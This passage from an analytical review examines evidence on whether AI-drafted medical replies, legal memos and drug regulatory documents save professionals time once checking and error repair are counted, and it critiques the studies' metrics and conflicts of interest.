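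A more recent claim that drafts slow doctors down has weaker support. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* announced an analysis of 146,000 conversations and said that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. However, in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used about 144,000 of those conversations to train models and tested drafts on about 700 messages. Software estimated how much text someone would have to add or delete to turn each draft into a reply a clinician had written, but no doctor edited any of the drafts.

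By this measure, the best models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would reduce editing by about 25%, compared with 24% if the draft were another clinician's reply. Much of the editing therefore seems to reflect differences in doctors' preferences, and a doctor might send a good reply that the software would have rewritten. Dartmouth leaves measuring how long doctors spend editing to future work.

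In the study, models without extra guidance asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians. This could waste a doctor's time, because even a polite, well-written draft is no help if the doctor has to discard it. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

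Tim Burdick, a physician who worked on the study, guesses that a draft saves doctors much time only if they change less than 30% of it. He also says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but neither figure was measured.

### Good drafts and poor ones

For longer work, the quality of the draft can make a large difference to the time saved. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) had 30 beginners write audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, for videos about two minutes long. For the easy videos, writing from scratch took an average of 38.4 minutes, correcting a poor AI draft took 30.0 minutes, and correcting a better one took 14.0.

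The poor drafts came from a bare instruction to describe each scene. The better ones came from a system built on GPT-4o that also used professional guidelines, the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes. People deleted an average of 11.3 passages from each poor draft and 1.1 from each better one. Four participants said that bad drafts could take more work than starting from scratch.

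Some of the 24 minutes saved by the better drafts came from people leaving most of the text alone, including some mistakes. In an origami video's instructions, a draft gave the turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 people corrected it. Most beginners might not be able to recognize this error, or they may not have looked for long enough.

Poor drafts also seem to distract people from what is missing. One cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and neither AI draft mentioned it. Of the 16 people writing from scratch, 14 included it. So did five of the eight who worked from the better draft, but only one of the six who worked from the poor one. These groups are tiny, but people who are busy deleting repetitive sentences plausibly have less attention left for the video.

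### Time saved and time felt

In the audio description study, 23 of the 30 participants thought working with AI drafts was faster, and on average it was. Experienced programmers in another study wrongly thought AI had sped them up. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, timed 16 open-source developers on 246 coding tasks in early 2025, allowing AI tools on a random selection of them. According to Lijo, who reanalyzed the data, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, so they believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster.

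The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 19% slowdown is for a typical task. Lijo finds that total hours rose by 24%, mainly because times varied more with AI, so unusually slow tasks pushed up the total. With a more cautious method for small samples, the possible range for the 19% figure just includes zero. It is also impossible to tell from the data how often AI helped, because each task was done only once, with or without AI. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

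METR repeated the study with tools from late 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers who returned from the first study were about 18% faster with AI. Only nine had returned, and METR warned that the choice of developers and tasks may have affected the result. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so the original slowdown is probably out of date. But people may be no better at judging their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with untimed estimates, such as the 100 hours that Eser and colleagues used for writing a regulatory summary by hand.

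### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI is often of negligible net value to lawyers because gains in efficiency bring a correspondingly greater need to verify. Above the Law quotes the paper's definition of net value, which subtracts the cost of checking the output for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

The argument is strongest for legal research. A lawyer is responsible for every statement in her brief, and she cannot tell from the draft alone which ones are false, so she has to check them all. She also has to search for cases the draft left out. By then she has done most of the research herself. In the equation, V is almost as large as H, so the maximum speedup is close to 1.

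A better model would not change this unless the lawyer could safely check less. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that she has no basis for checking less without measured error rates for her tool and task. American Bar Association guidance allows less checking if earlier testing gives her good reason to rely on the results. But experience with a tool can mislead her, because its performance may change even when its name and version stay the same.

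In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj also suggests that the more we trust AI, the more its mistakes will cost clients and the more important checking will become. He calls this paradox a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner replies to Yuvaraj that lawyers already verify juniors' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts. The practitioner says that editing even a draft of 60% quality is faster than writing every word, and accuses Yuvaraj of relying on general chatbots and outdated studies and of having no data on how long lawyers take. That last criticism is fair, but the reply contains no timings either.

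A British lawyer objects in the comments that an invented case is unusually slow to check, because you can search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist. Cases found in a textbook or a legal database rarely cause this problem, so how long lawyers' usual checks take is not a perfect guide to how long they will need to check AI drafts.

It is also unclear how quickly the problem is shrinking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT and found that false legal citations did not fall consistently. Charlotin's count of court cases involving invented citations fell in 2026, but the count depends on lawyers' habits as well as on the models.

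The equation shows where each side is right. Yuvaraj is close to right about, for example, a research memo that would take 10 hours without AI, 7 for research and 3 for writing. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes instructing an AI system, which drafts the whole memo, she then needs 7 hours to read the cases and look for missing ones. Her speedup is at most 10 / 7.25, or about 1.4, and if repairs take another two hours, she saves only 45 minutes.

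Now suppose she does the research first and asks the AI system to turn her notes into a memo that would take her 3 hours to write. If she spends 15 minutes on instructions and 30 minutes comparing the draft with notes she already knows, the work could be up to four times faster. The practitioner in Slaw has this kind of editing in mind.

Cybersecurity Law & Strategy (2026) bases the amount of checking on the importance of the task, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. But the difficulty of finding errors may matter more. In Lijo's model, if a missed error becomes about ten times as harmful, the best checking time rises by about 2.3κ, where κ is the time it takes to find an error. That adds less than 12 minutes if finding an error takes 5 minutes, but more than four and a half hours if it takes two hours because the lawyer has to research the point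 again.

Professional rules can also keep checking time from falling as drafts improve. The federal appeals court in Denver now requires a human to verify every cited authority and quotation, so a better model can leave a lawyer fewer errors to fix but doesn't reduce the number of citations and quotations to check.

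## Speed and quality in trials of legal work

Neither Yuvaraj nor his critic in Slaw had timed any lawyers. In trials since 2023, law professors have randomly chosen which law students may use AI, and those with AI have usually finished faster. Graders have often preferred their work too, although the scores reward polish as well as accuracy. Experienced lawyers may check AI output differently from students.

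### GPT-4 in 2023

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first of these trials, which was run in the summer of 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4. After several hours of training, 60 students at the University of Minnesota each completed four tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. One task was to draft a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Graders marked the work without knowing which pieces had been done with GPT-4.

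| Task | Change in time with GPT-4 | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | −11.8% | −0.07 |

The time savings were large, but the grades hardly changed. A step from B to B+ is about 0.33 on this scale, so even the gain on the contract was less than one step. GPT-4 helped least with the client memo, perhaps because memos depend more on legal analysis and less on standard wording.

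Where GPT-4 improved quality, the students who did worse without it gained the most. Fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. Before they knew their results, the students correctly guessed which tasks GPT-4 had helped with.

Choi and colleagues timed each task as a whole and graded the result, so their trial does not show how long students spent checking GPT-4's text or how many errors they left in it. The researchers expected lawyers to save even more time in the future as they gained specialized software, better models and more practice.

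### Six tasks with newer tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2024 trial of two newer tools with 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, was built on GPT-4o and drew on legal sources it retrieved. Both companies supplied their tools free but did not fund the study.

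Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). Blind graders scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The overall quality score was the average of these five scores.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both saved time on five of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the preprint's savings as 14–37% for Vincent AI and 12–28% for o1-preview. GPT-4 had saved 12–32% the year before. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the newer tools don't seem to have saved much more time than GPT-4. That would make sense if students still needed as long to read the materials and check the draft.

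Quality improved more than it had with GPT-4. Each tool produced statistically significant gains on four tasks, which Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists:

| Task | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a client | Better | No clear gain |
| Legal memo for a partner | Better | Better |
| Analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Nondisclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |
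| Motion to consolidate | Better | Better |
| Persuasive letter | No clear gain | Better |

On those tasks, overall quality rose by 8–15% with Vincent AI and by about 10–28% with o1-preview. Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement, the only task that involved a business deal rather than a dispute. This is weak evidence that AI is bad at contracts, because GPT-4 had helped most with a contract in the earlier trial.

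Much of the improvement was in how the work read. Suppose a student's memo scores 4 on all five criteria. If AI raises the scores for organization, clarity and professionalism to 5 but leaves accuracy and analysis at 4, the overall score rises 15%, from 4 to 4.6. That is as large as any gain from Vincent AI.

Vincent AI did not clearly improve accuracy on any task and reduced it on one. Students using o1-preview were more accurate when they analyzed a complaint, a task that focused on a single document they had been given. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three of the six tasks, so its benefits went beyond style.

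### Invented material in the finished work

Schwarcz and colleagues also counted hallucinations (invented material) in the work students submitted. They found 11 in the assignments done with o1-preview, 3 in those done with Vincent AI and 4 in those done without AI. The students had finished checking, so these are errors they missed. The counts don't include other kinds of error, such as leaving out a controlling case.

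The totals are also too small to rank the tools with much confidence. If every student completed all six tasks, each total comes from 254 assignments. If AI made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. But vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised that its tool hallucinated even less than the law students, based on three errors for the tool and four for the students.

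This trial did not measure checking time separately. Students reported the total minutes each task took, and their impressions of the tools were not very reliable. They thought o1-preview helped more with speed and Vincent AI more with quality, but the results showed the opposite.

### Productivity and time saved

The published article's headline result is a productivity gain of 50–130% on five of the six tasks. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as:

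productivity = overall quality score / minutes taken

A productivity gain is different from time saved. If a tool cuts the time by 37% and quality stays the same, productivity rises by 1 / 0.63 − 1, or 59%. A 10-hour job would then take 6.3 hours, but a reader who took the 59% as time saved would expect it to take about 4.

People can also raise their measured productivity by checking less. Suppose a student drafts a memo in 60 minutes, spends another 20 checking it and scores 5, which makes her productivity 0.0625 points per minute. If she skips the check and her score falls to 4.5, her productivity rises by 20%, to 0.075, even though a client might prefer the checked memo.

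The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported productivity gains of 34–140% for o1-preview, some of them larger than the average times and scores can explain. The largest time saving and the largest quality gain were both 28%. Even if both came from the same task, together they would raise productivity by only 78%.

The higher figures probably come from averaging each student's productivity, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finishes very quickly. For example, two students might each score 5 in 100 minutes without AI. With AI, they might still score 5, but one in 20 minutes and the other in 120. Their average time would fall by 30%, while their average productivity would almost triple. A law firm estimating how many hours the tool would save should use the time figures.

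The published range of 50–130% also differs from the preprint's, which gave separate gains of 38–115% for Vincent AI and 34–140% for o1-preview. A revised version that Schwarcz and colleagues released in 2025 already had the single range. Merging the two original ranges would give 34–140%, so the researchers must have changed some of the estimates, or which ones counted as statistically significant, as well as how they presented them.

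### Summaries and highlighting

AI tools can also help people read documents rather than draft them. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find passages in legal complaints and judge their quality. Each student had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the complaint, both, or neither.

Highlighting cut the time by about 30% without reducing quality on any of the researchers' measures. Summaries changed neither time nor quality. Students given both worked faster than those given neither, but slower than those given only highlighting.

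The likely reason is that students with a summary still had to find the passages. Highlighting showed them where to look, and they still read the original text. However, the task suited highlighting because much of it involved finding text. A summary might be more useful to someone deciding which of 50 complaints to read first.

The students were not checking an AI draft, so the trial did not measure checking time or audit finished documents for errors. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Norkute and others, that timed two legally trained employees as they reviewed one-sentence AI summaries of complaints for accuracy and writing. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI model cut their average time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary did not save time.

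That result comes from only two reviewers, so it may not apply to other people. The reviewers also said that the highlighting made them trust the summaries more, so they may have saved some of the 65 seconds by checking less carefully. Two of the four researchers behind the larger student trial work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI products.

Where the highlighting appears seems to matter. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, highlighting suspicious words in a draft translation did not make translators consistently faster. In the two legal studies, the helpful highlighting was in the source documents, where a reader can spend a long time finding the right page.

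### Checking debt cases with cited recommendations

A trial at Stanford comes closest to measuring verification by itself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt collection cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a trial. Court staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements, and the researchers estimate that staff have about four minutes per case.

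Law students, trained and supervised by lawyers, looked for errors in 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a lawsuit filed too late, should have prevented the judgment. Inconsistencies in 10% should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before the judgment. A case could fall into more than one category.

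The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each requirement. It first retrieves relevant pages and picks out quotations and tables. Software then looks for each one in the original file, discards any it can't find and replaces the rest with the exact original text. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing this evidence. This process should remove invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one or miss a relevant page.

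In the trial, 66 law students reviewed cases after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant did half of the reviews, and students without it did the rest. Everyone had the same checklist of requirements and up to 10 minutes per case. The researchers compared the students' decisions with answers that at least two of three trained annotators had agreed on.

Students with the assistant spent 25.9% less time on the average requirement, or about 37 seconds instead of 49. They spent nearly all of that time checking, because the system had already prepared its recommendations and they did not have to write prompts. They were only about 1.35 times as fast with the assistant, even though the relevant quotation was on the screen.

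Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of 6.0%. The average error rate roughly halved, from about 12% to 6%.

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
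| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Accuracy improved most clearly on the first three requirements, where a reviewer has to search several pages for a particular fact. Tracing the ownership of a debt takes more reasoning, and the 18% time saving on that task could be due to chance.

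The table also shows that the students added little to the AI's accuracy. Average accuracy across the seven requirements was about 88% for students working alone, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for students working with the AI. The difference between the AI alone and students working with it was not statistically significant. Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without AI had judged correctly.

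Many of the avoided errors were false alarms. When students without AI rejected a case because of the written-off balance, they were right only 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students with AI. AI made less difference to the number of real defects students found. Of 14 problems with the written-off balance, students found 11 without AI and 12 with it. Both groups missed three of the six defects in the ownership records. The exception was requests that went beyond the original complaint, where students found 11 of 18 defects without AI and 17 with it.

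This trial both timed the checking and counted the errors that remained. Its task was easier than most because each decision was a yes or no on a fixed list. The list also included what should be in the file, so students did not have to notice omissions unprompted.

### Before, during and after the thinking

The trials so far gave students AI for a whole task or not at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested what happens when AI is available for only part of a project. They expected that students who used AI to learn the law would do worse once it was taken away.

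About 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota worked on an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that stay attached to an object when someone sells it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four stages:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo stating the rule and its exceptions. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had no AI.
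2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in 10 minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the law to a client's problem. They could consult their own first memo but could not use AI.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo in 20 minutes.

In the first stage, the researchers gave half of the students a draft-then-verify workflow. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* (May 2026), Schwarcz says these students were told to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, read the sources themselves and check the answer against them. They were also supposed to ask follow-up questions about anything unclear.

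These students finished faster and did much better work. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports an improvement of 50–70%, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports nearly 60%. Both figures are far higher than the 8–28% in the trial with Vincent AI and o1-preview, though the tasks and grading were different. The time covered reading, prompting and checking together. The reported gains are in graded quality rather than in the number of errors left in the memos.

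The trial did not grade Gemini's unedited answers, so it is hard to tell how much the students' checking contributed. Salinas (2026) reports that law professors preferred the model's answers to those of individual instructors an average of 75.92% of the time, so a student who handed in Gemini's draft unchanged might also have done well.

The instructions may also have helped. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, conclude that training users is critical to productivity gains from AI in legal analysis. But training can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the consultants who became faster but more often wrong after an overview of prompting. Teaching students to check a draft against its sources is very different from teaching them to get a draft quickly.

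### Work after the AI is gone

The researchers found no sign that early AI use had reduced comprehension, contrary to their prediction about the later stages. Students who had used Gemini wrote better second memos, without its help, than students who had not used it.

Schwarcz thinks that AI helped these students understand the rules, and that this understanding carried over to the second memo. As evidence, he says that their advantage on the second memo disappears after adjusting for how well each student did on the first. This fits his explanation, but a simpler one is that students could use their first memos as notes while writing the second, and those who had used Gemini had better notes. If the notes produced the advantage, adjusting for their quality would also make it disappear.

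The multiple-choice test could help separate these explanations, because students took it without their notes. The researchers concluded from it that AI had done no harm, a weaker result than the improvement in the second memo. A future trial could test whether the advantage remains when students no longer have the first memo at the application stage.

A junior associate might benefit from an accurate AI-assisted summary of the law when preparing for a hearing, whether she remembers the law or has to consult the summary. The trial lasted about three hours, so it can't show whether years of working this way would weaken her ability to write the summary herself. Schwarcz considers this loss of skill the larger risk and bans AI in his first-year classes.

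### When AI revises a good memo

The last stage reversed the usual workflow, with AI suggesting changes to memos the students had written and the students accepting or rejecting them. Weak memos tended to improve, while strong ones often got slightly worse. The lawyer in Noland also wrote his own drafts first, but he didn't read them after AI had changed them.

Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to Gemini, though he says this is speculation. A small change in wording can make a precise legal statement ambiguous, and the original writer may not notice because she still knows what she meant.

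As with the edited abstracts, regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern, because very high and very low grades tend to move toward the average the next time. Everyone used Gemini at this stage, so there was no group revising without AI from which to estimate the size of this effect.

Model quality could also matter. Schwarcz says that in some of his earlier research, GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt stronger ones, while o1-preview and Vincent AI helped both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer than either, so the harm to strong memos probably came more from the revision task than from a weak model, though current models may revise more carefully.

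The researchers advise against using AI when tired or short of time, though that is when lawyers most want to use it. A lawyer who wants AI to polish a finished memo could ask for a list of suggested changes instead of a new version. She would then have to check only the changes, because the sentences she had already verified would stay as they were.

### Trials with practising lawyers

Students are a reasonable stand-in for junior associates, who do similar work a year or two later, but less so for a partner who has handled the same kind of dispute for 20 years. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI, because much of their job is already judging other people's drafts and asking what is missing. He would like to test this but says a trial would probably need at least 100 lawyers for three hours each, and he hasn't found the money.

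*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is a registered trial with up to 350 patent lawyers from firms that draft patents for Google. The plan was to give about two-thirds of them a specialized AI tool and training. The AI group was larger partly to help Google meet its targets for recruiting users.

The registration describes a study in two parts. In the first, lawyers draft sections of a patent, then critique and mark up two sample drafts. They do this at the start and again three months later, and report how long each task takes. In the second, Google's patent lawyers grade real patent drafts without knowing whether the drafters had access to AI. Data collection was due to end in 2025, and the registration contains no results.

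This design would separate writing time from reviewing time, which the Minnesota trials did not do. But the lawyers review sample drafts that the researchers supply, and they might spend a different amount of time checking AI text they had requested themselves. The graders also score each patent from 1 to 5 for technical accuracy and completeness. Those scores could reflect omissions that a count of invented sources would not include, but they would not show how many errors the lawyers found and how many they missed.

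## Speed and quality in regulatory documents

The evidence on AI drafting is weaker for drug applications than for law. The Minnesota trials randomly assigned students to work with or without AI, whereas most published figures for drug applications come from companies that sell drafting tools or helped build them. Some of these figures compare a measured time for the AI with a human time that nobody measured.

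### What the documents contain

An investigational new drug application includes reports of laboratory and animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug, and the plan for the proposed human trial. Eser and colleagues note that an application often has 50 to 70 study reports, each of which can run to several hundred pages. The company therefore also writes summaries of what the drug does in the body (pharmacology), how the body absorbs and removes it (pharmacokinetics), and what harm it causes (toxicology).

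A wrong or missing value in these summaries can affect the first people to take the drug. Suppose rats showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the company works out the first human dose from that figure. If the dosing liquid was only half as strong as its label, the rats received 25 milligrams per kilogram, and the volunteers will have half the intended safety margin. The dose formulation analysis would reveal this. Without it, an FDA reviewer can't tell from the summary whether the animals got the intended dose.

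A clinical study report describes a single trial in people, including its design, statistical methods and results. Companies submit these reports when they ask regulators to approve a drug. Writers work from the trial's protocol, its statistical analysis plan, and a large set of tables, listings and figures. ICON, a company that runs trials for drug makers, warns in *Why augmentation, not automation, is the better approach to intelligent medical writing* that small misunderstandings in the data-heavy sections can lead to larger errors elsewhere. For example, if 12 of 240 patients had a side effect, the rate is 5%. If the draft misstates 240 as 204, the rate becomes 5.9%, and a writer may repeat the wrong rate in the safety discussion, the conclusions and the overall summary of the company's trials.

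### Two past applications at Takeda

Eser and colleagues tested AutoIND on two applications that Takeda had filed, in June 2021 and January 2024, and that the FDA had cleared. Both drugs were large molecules, a class that includes antibodies. AutoIND ran on an October 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now well out of date.

| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Study reports | 61 | 58 |
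| Source pages | 18,870 | 11,425 |
| AI first draft (measured) | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Human first draft (estimated) | about 100 hours | about 100 hours |
| Reported time saving | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| Overall quality score | 69.58% | 77.85% |

The AI times came from a time-tracking app and include uploading the PDFs and extracting their text. The estimate for human writers must be rough, because it is about 100 hours for each application even though the first had 65% more source pages.

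A writer who spent 100 hours on the first application would have had 19 seconds for each source page, even if the writing itself took no time. Either the writers read only the important parts of the reports or the real total was higher. Checking the AI draft by reading every page would take about 315 hours at a minute per page, so the checker can save time only if they can go straight to the right page.

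Eser and colleagues report that the time saving is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this doesn't tell us much, because there were only two applications and nobody measured the human times. They also report that output rose from 0.2 pages an hour to 12.1, or about 60-fold, although drafting was only 27 to 38 times faster. Pages per hour counts extra length as extra output, and the AI drafts used three to five times as many words as experts would, which probably explains the difference.

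The 97% figure excludes some human work before the draft, as well as checking and repair. A regulatory writer and an AI engineer first refined the prompts on five study reports from each application. They sensibly kept those reports out of the quality scoring, but the recorded hours cover only the drafting tasks. This setup time would matter more to a small company filing its first application than to one that could spread it across dozens.

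Eser and colleagues expect the AI draft to keep its advantage through several rounds of revision. They may be right, since the AI draft starts about 96 hours ahead and a human first draft needs revision too. To find out, they would need to time both methods until the summaries were ready to file.

Takeda and Weave, the company that makes AutoIND, paid for the study, and both had an interest in a good result. Four of the study's eight authors work for Weave and own shares in it. The other four are listed under Takeda, and three of them own Takeda shares. The fourth, a consultant with no shares in either company, carried out the expert analysis of the drafts.

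### Accurate but incomplete

One regulatory writer scored the drafts on seven qualities, using a scale from 0 (not present) to 3 (fully compliant). An acceptable draft scores 2 out of 3, or 67%, so the overall scores of 70% and 78% are a little better than acceptable. But these averages hide large differences:

| Quality | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all sections | above 89% | above 89% |
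| Completeness, pharmacokinetics | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness, toxicology | 32% | 59% |
| Conciseness, pharmacokinetics | 30% | 66% |
| Emphasis, toxicology | 6.7% | 37% |

A section rated poor on every criterion would score 33%. The toxicology summary for the first application scored about that for completeness and far less for emphasis, so the assessor must have given it zero on most of the emphasis criteria. A missing result is most likely to affect someone's safety in the toxicology section.

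Low emphasis meant that the drafts described buffer recipes and equipment at length and gave the findings too little space. They also used phrases such as "at higher doses" instead of giving the doses. An FDA reviewer would have to go back to the study report to find the dose at which harm began, which a summary should make unnecessary.

The 89% for correctness is the assessor's score for accuracy, not the share of statements that were true or of drafts that were free of errors. A draft can score well while containing a serious mistake, such as the onset time given as 11 hours instead of 7. A trial team that relied on that figure and began watching volunteers at hour 10 would miss the first three hours after onset. Other drafts reported a decrease as an increase, claimed that an effect grew with the dose when it did not, and described harmful effects that the study had not reported.

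About 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design, such as the number of animals in each group. Some left out results from the control group, the animals that did not get the drug. Without those results, a reader can't check whether the drug caused an effect.

Nobody scored the human-written summaries in the same way, although Takeda had them and the FDA had already cleared them. If the assessor had scored both sets blind, we would know whether 32% for completeness is unusual. More than one assessor would have shown how much the scores depended on one person's taste, especially for clarity and emphasis.

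Eser and colleagues conclude from the overall scores that 10–25% of the content needed revision. This estimate is also hard to accept, because they found that most cases needed cutting and most needed material moved.

### The claim of no critical errors

The claim that the drafts contained no critical regulatory errors conflicts with the missing dose formulation analysis noted earlier. Eser and colleagues had defined critical errors in advance as misrepresentations or omissions "likely to alter regulatory interpretation of safety, efficacy, or compliance," and gave that omission as one of two examples.

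The other example was attributing a no observed adverse effect level incorrectly, and AutoIND did that too, in experiments outside living animals.

The paper's expert panel concluded that no single error would necessarily stop a regulator from accepting the document, though together the errors would require an expert's attention. That view could be defended. The study reports go to the FDA along with the summaries, so a reviewer could look up the missing analysis, and an expert might ignore a no observed adverse effect level for an experiment on cells because it is so obviously out of place. But if an error counted only when it would stop a regulator from accepting the document, the two examples should not have been in the definition. Elsewhere, the paper describes the omissions as making the documents unsuitable for submission.

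The abstract includes the definition and the claim of no critical errors, but not the 100% omission rate, so a manager who read nothing else might decide that the drafts needed only a light edit for style.

An error that occurs every time is easy to plan for. Eser and colleagues suggest software with required fields, which could stop a draft from going forward without the dose formulation analysis. The wrong onset time is harder to deal with because the number 11 looks plausible.

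### Clinical study reports at Merck

The drug company Merck and the consultancy McKinsey developed an AI system for drafting clinical study reports. In an undated announcement, McKinsey reports that the average time for a first draft fell by 56%, from 180 hours to 80, including full human review, and that the number of errors in the drafts fell by half.

Merck's 56% and Takeda's 97% measure different things, because McKinsey counted the time people spend reviewing Merck's draft, while Eser and colleagues counted only the time AutoIND took to produce one. Merck's system produces its draft in about five minutes. If McKinsey had compared only those five minutes with the original 180 hours, it could have reported a saving of 99.95%. If Takeda's writers needed 40 hours to review and correct AutoIND's first draft, their saving would also fall to 56%.

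Almost all of the remaining 80 hours must be human work, so a faster model would hardly help Merck.

McKinsey also reports that the time to complete a report fell from two or three weeks to three or four days. This is calendar time, which a company can also shorten by assigning more people. Calendar time matters to patients waiting for a drug, but it doesn't show how much work the AI saved.

Along with introducing the AI, Merck redesigned jobs and procedures and trained the writers, and these changes may account for some of the 100 hours saved. No comparison group of writers got the new procedures without the AI. The announcement also doesn't give the model's name or the number of reports used to calculate the averages.

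If errors really fell by half, that would mean Merck did not trade accuracy for speed. But McKinsey counts mistakes in typography along with mistakes in data, messaging, citations and terminology. Suppose a draft has 40 typographical errors and 10 wrong figures. Removing 25 typographical errors would cut the total by half and leave every wrong figure in place. To judge the improvement, we would need separate counts for each type of error, and a count of the errors left in the reports Merck submitted.

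### Other companies' figures

Companies that include human work in their figures usually report smaller savings. In *As FDA pushes agency-wide generative AI* (Buntz, 2025), Timothy Martin of Yseop, which sells AI writing software to drug companies, puts the typical saving on clinical study reports at around 30%. He says it can reach 50–70% for some large documents when people remain responsible for accuracy. ICON's September 2026 article also reports a saving of about 30% for drafting, based on the company's internal experience.

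Toussi, Blanchett and colleagues reported a much larger saving in *AI-Assisted RWE Study Design and Reporting*, presented at a conference in November 2026. They tested a set of tools called EvidenceAi on documents for studies of real-world evidence (data from ordinary medical care). They report that the tools cut human effort by 98%, from an average of 58.7 hours to minutes. As at Takeda, the human times were estimates.

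The result is preliminary because it rests on 15 responses covering seven types of document, or about two per type. Participants rated the AI documents better than human ones in 93% of cases, which may mean 14 of the 15. They also reviewed and scored the documents, but a careful review of a full study report seems unlikely to fit into a few minutes.

| Document and company | What the figure compares | Time saved |
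|---|---|---|
| Study summaries, Takeda and Weave | Measured AI draft with estimated human draft | 97% |
| Real-world study documents, EvidenceAi | AI draft with estimated human effort | about 98% |
| Clinical study reports, Merck | Human-reviewed first drafts before and after AI | 56% |
| Clinical study reports, Yseop | Typical drafting time with and without AI | about 30% |
| Clinical study reports, ICON | Drafting timelines with and without AI | about 30% |

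Every figure in the table comes from a company that stands to gain from it. The figures may still be accurate, and the lower ones are believable partly because the companies would benefit more from reporting higher ones. But none of these companies has published enough detail for an outsider to check the time saved on a finished document.

Some documents may still allow very large savings. A clinical study report can include patient narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to individual patients, and a large trial might need tens of thousands of them. Martin told Buntz that a writer at Lilly, another drug company, used to need at least four hours for each narrative, and that software now produces them in seconds from structured data. Even if someone spent 30 minutes checking each one, the saving would be about 88%. Narratives suit AI because they are repetitive and the facts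 are already in a database, so the checker knows where to look.

### Evidence from medical notes

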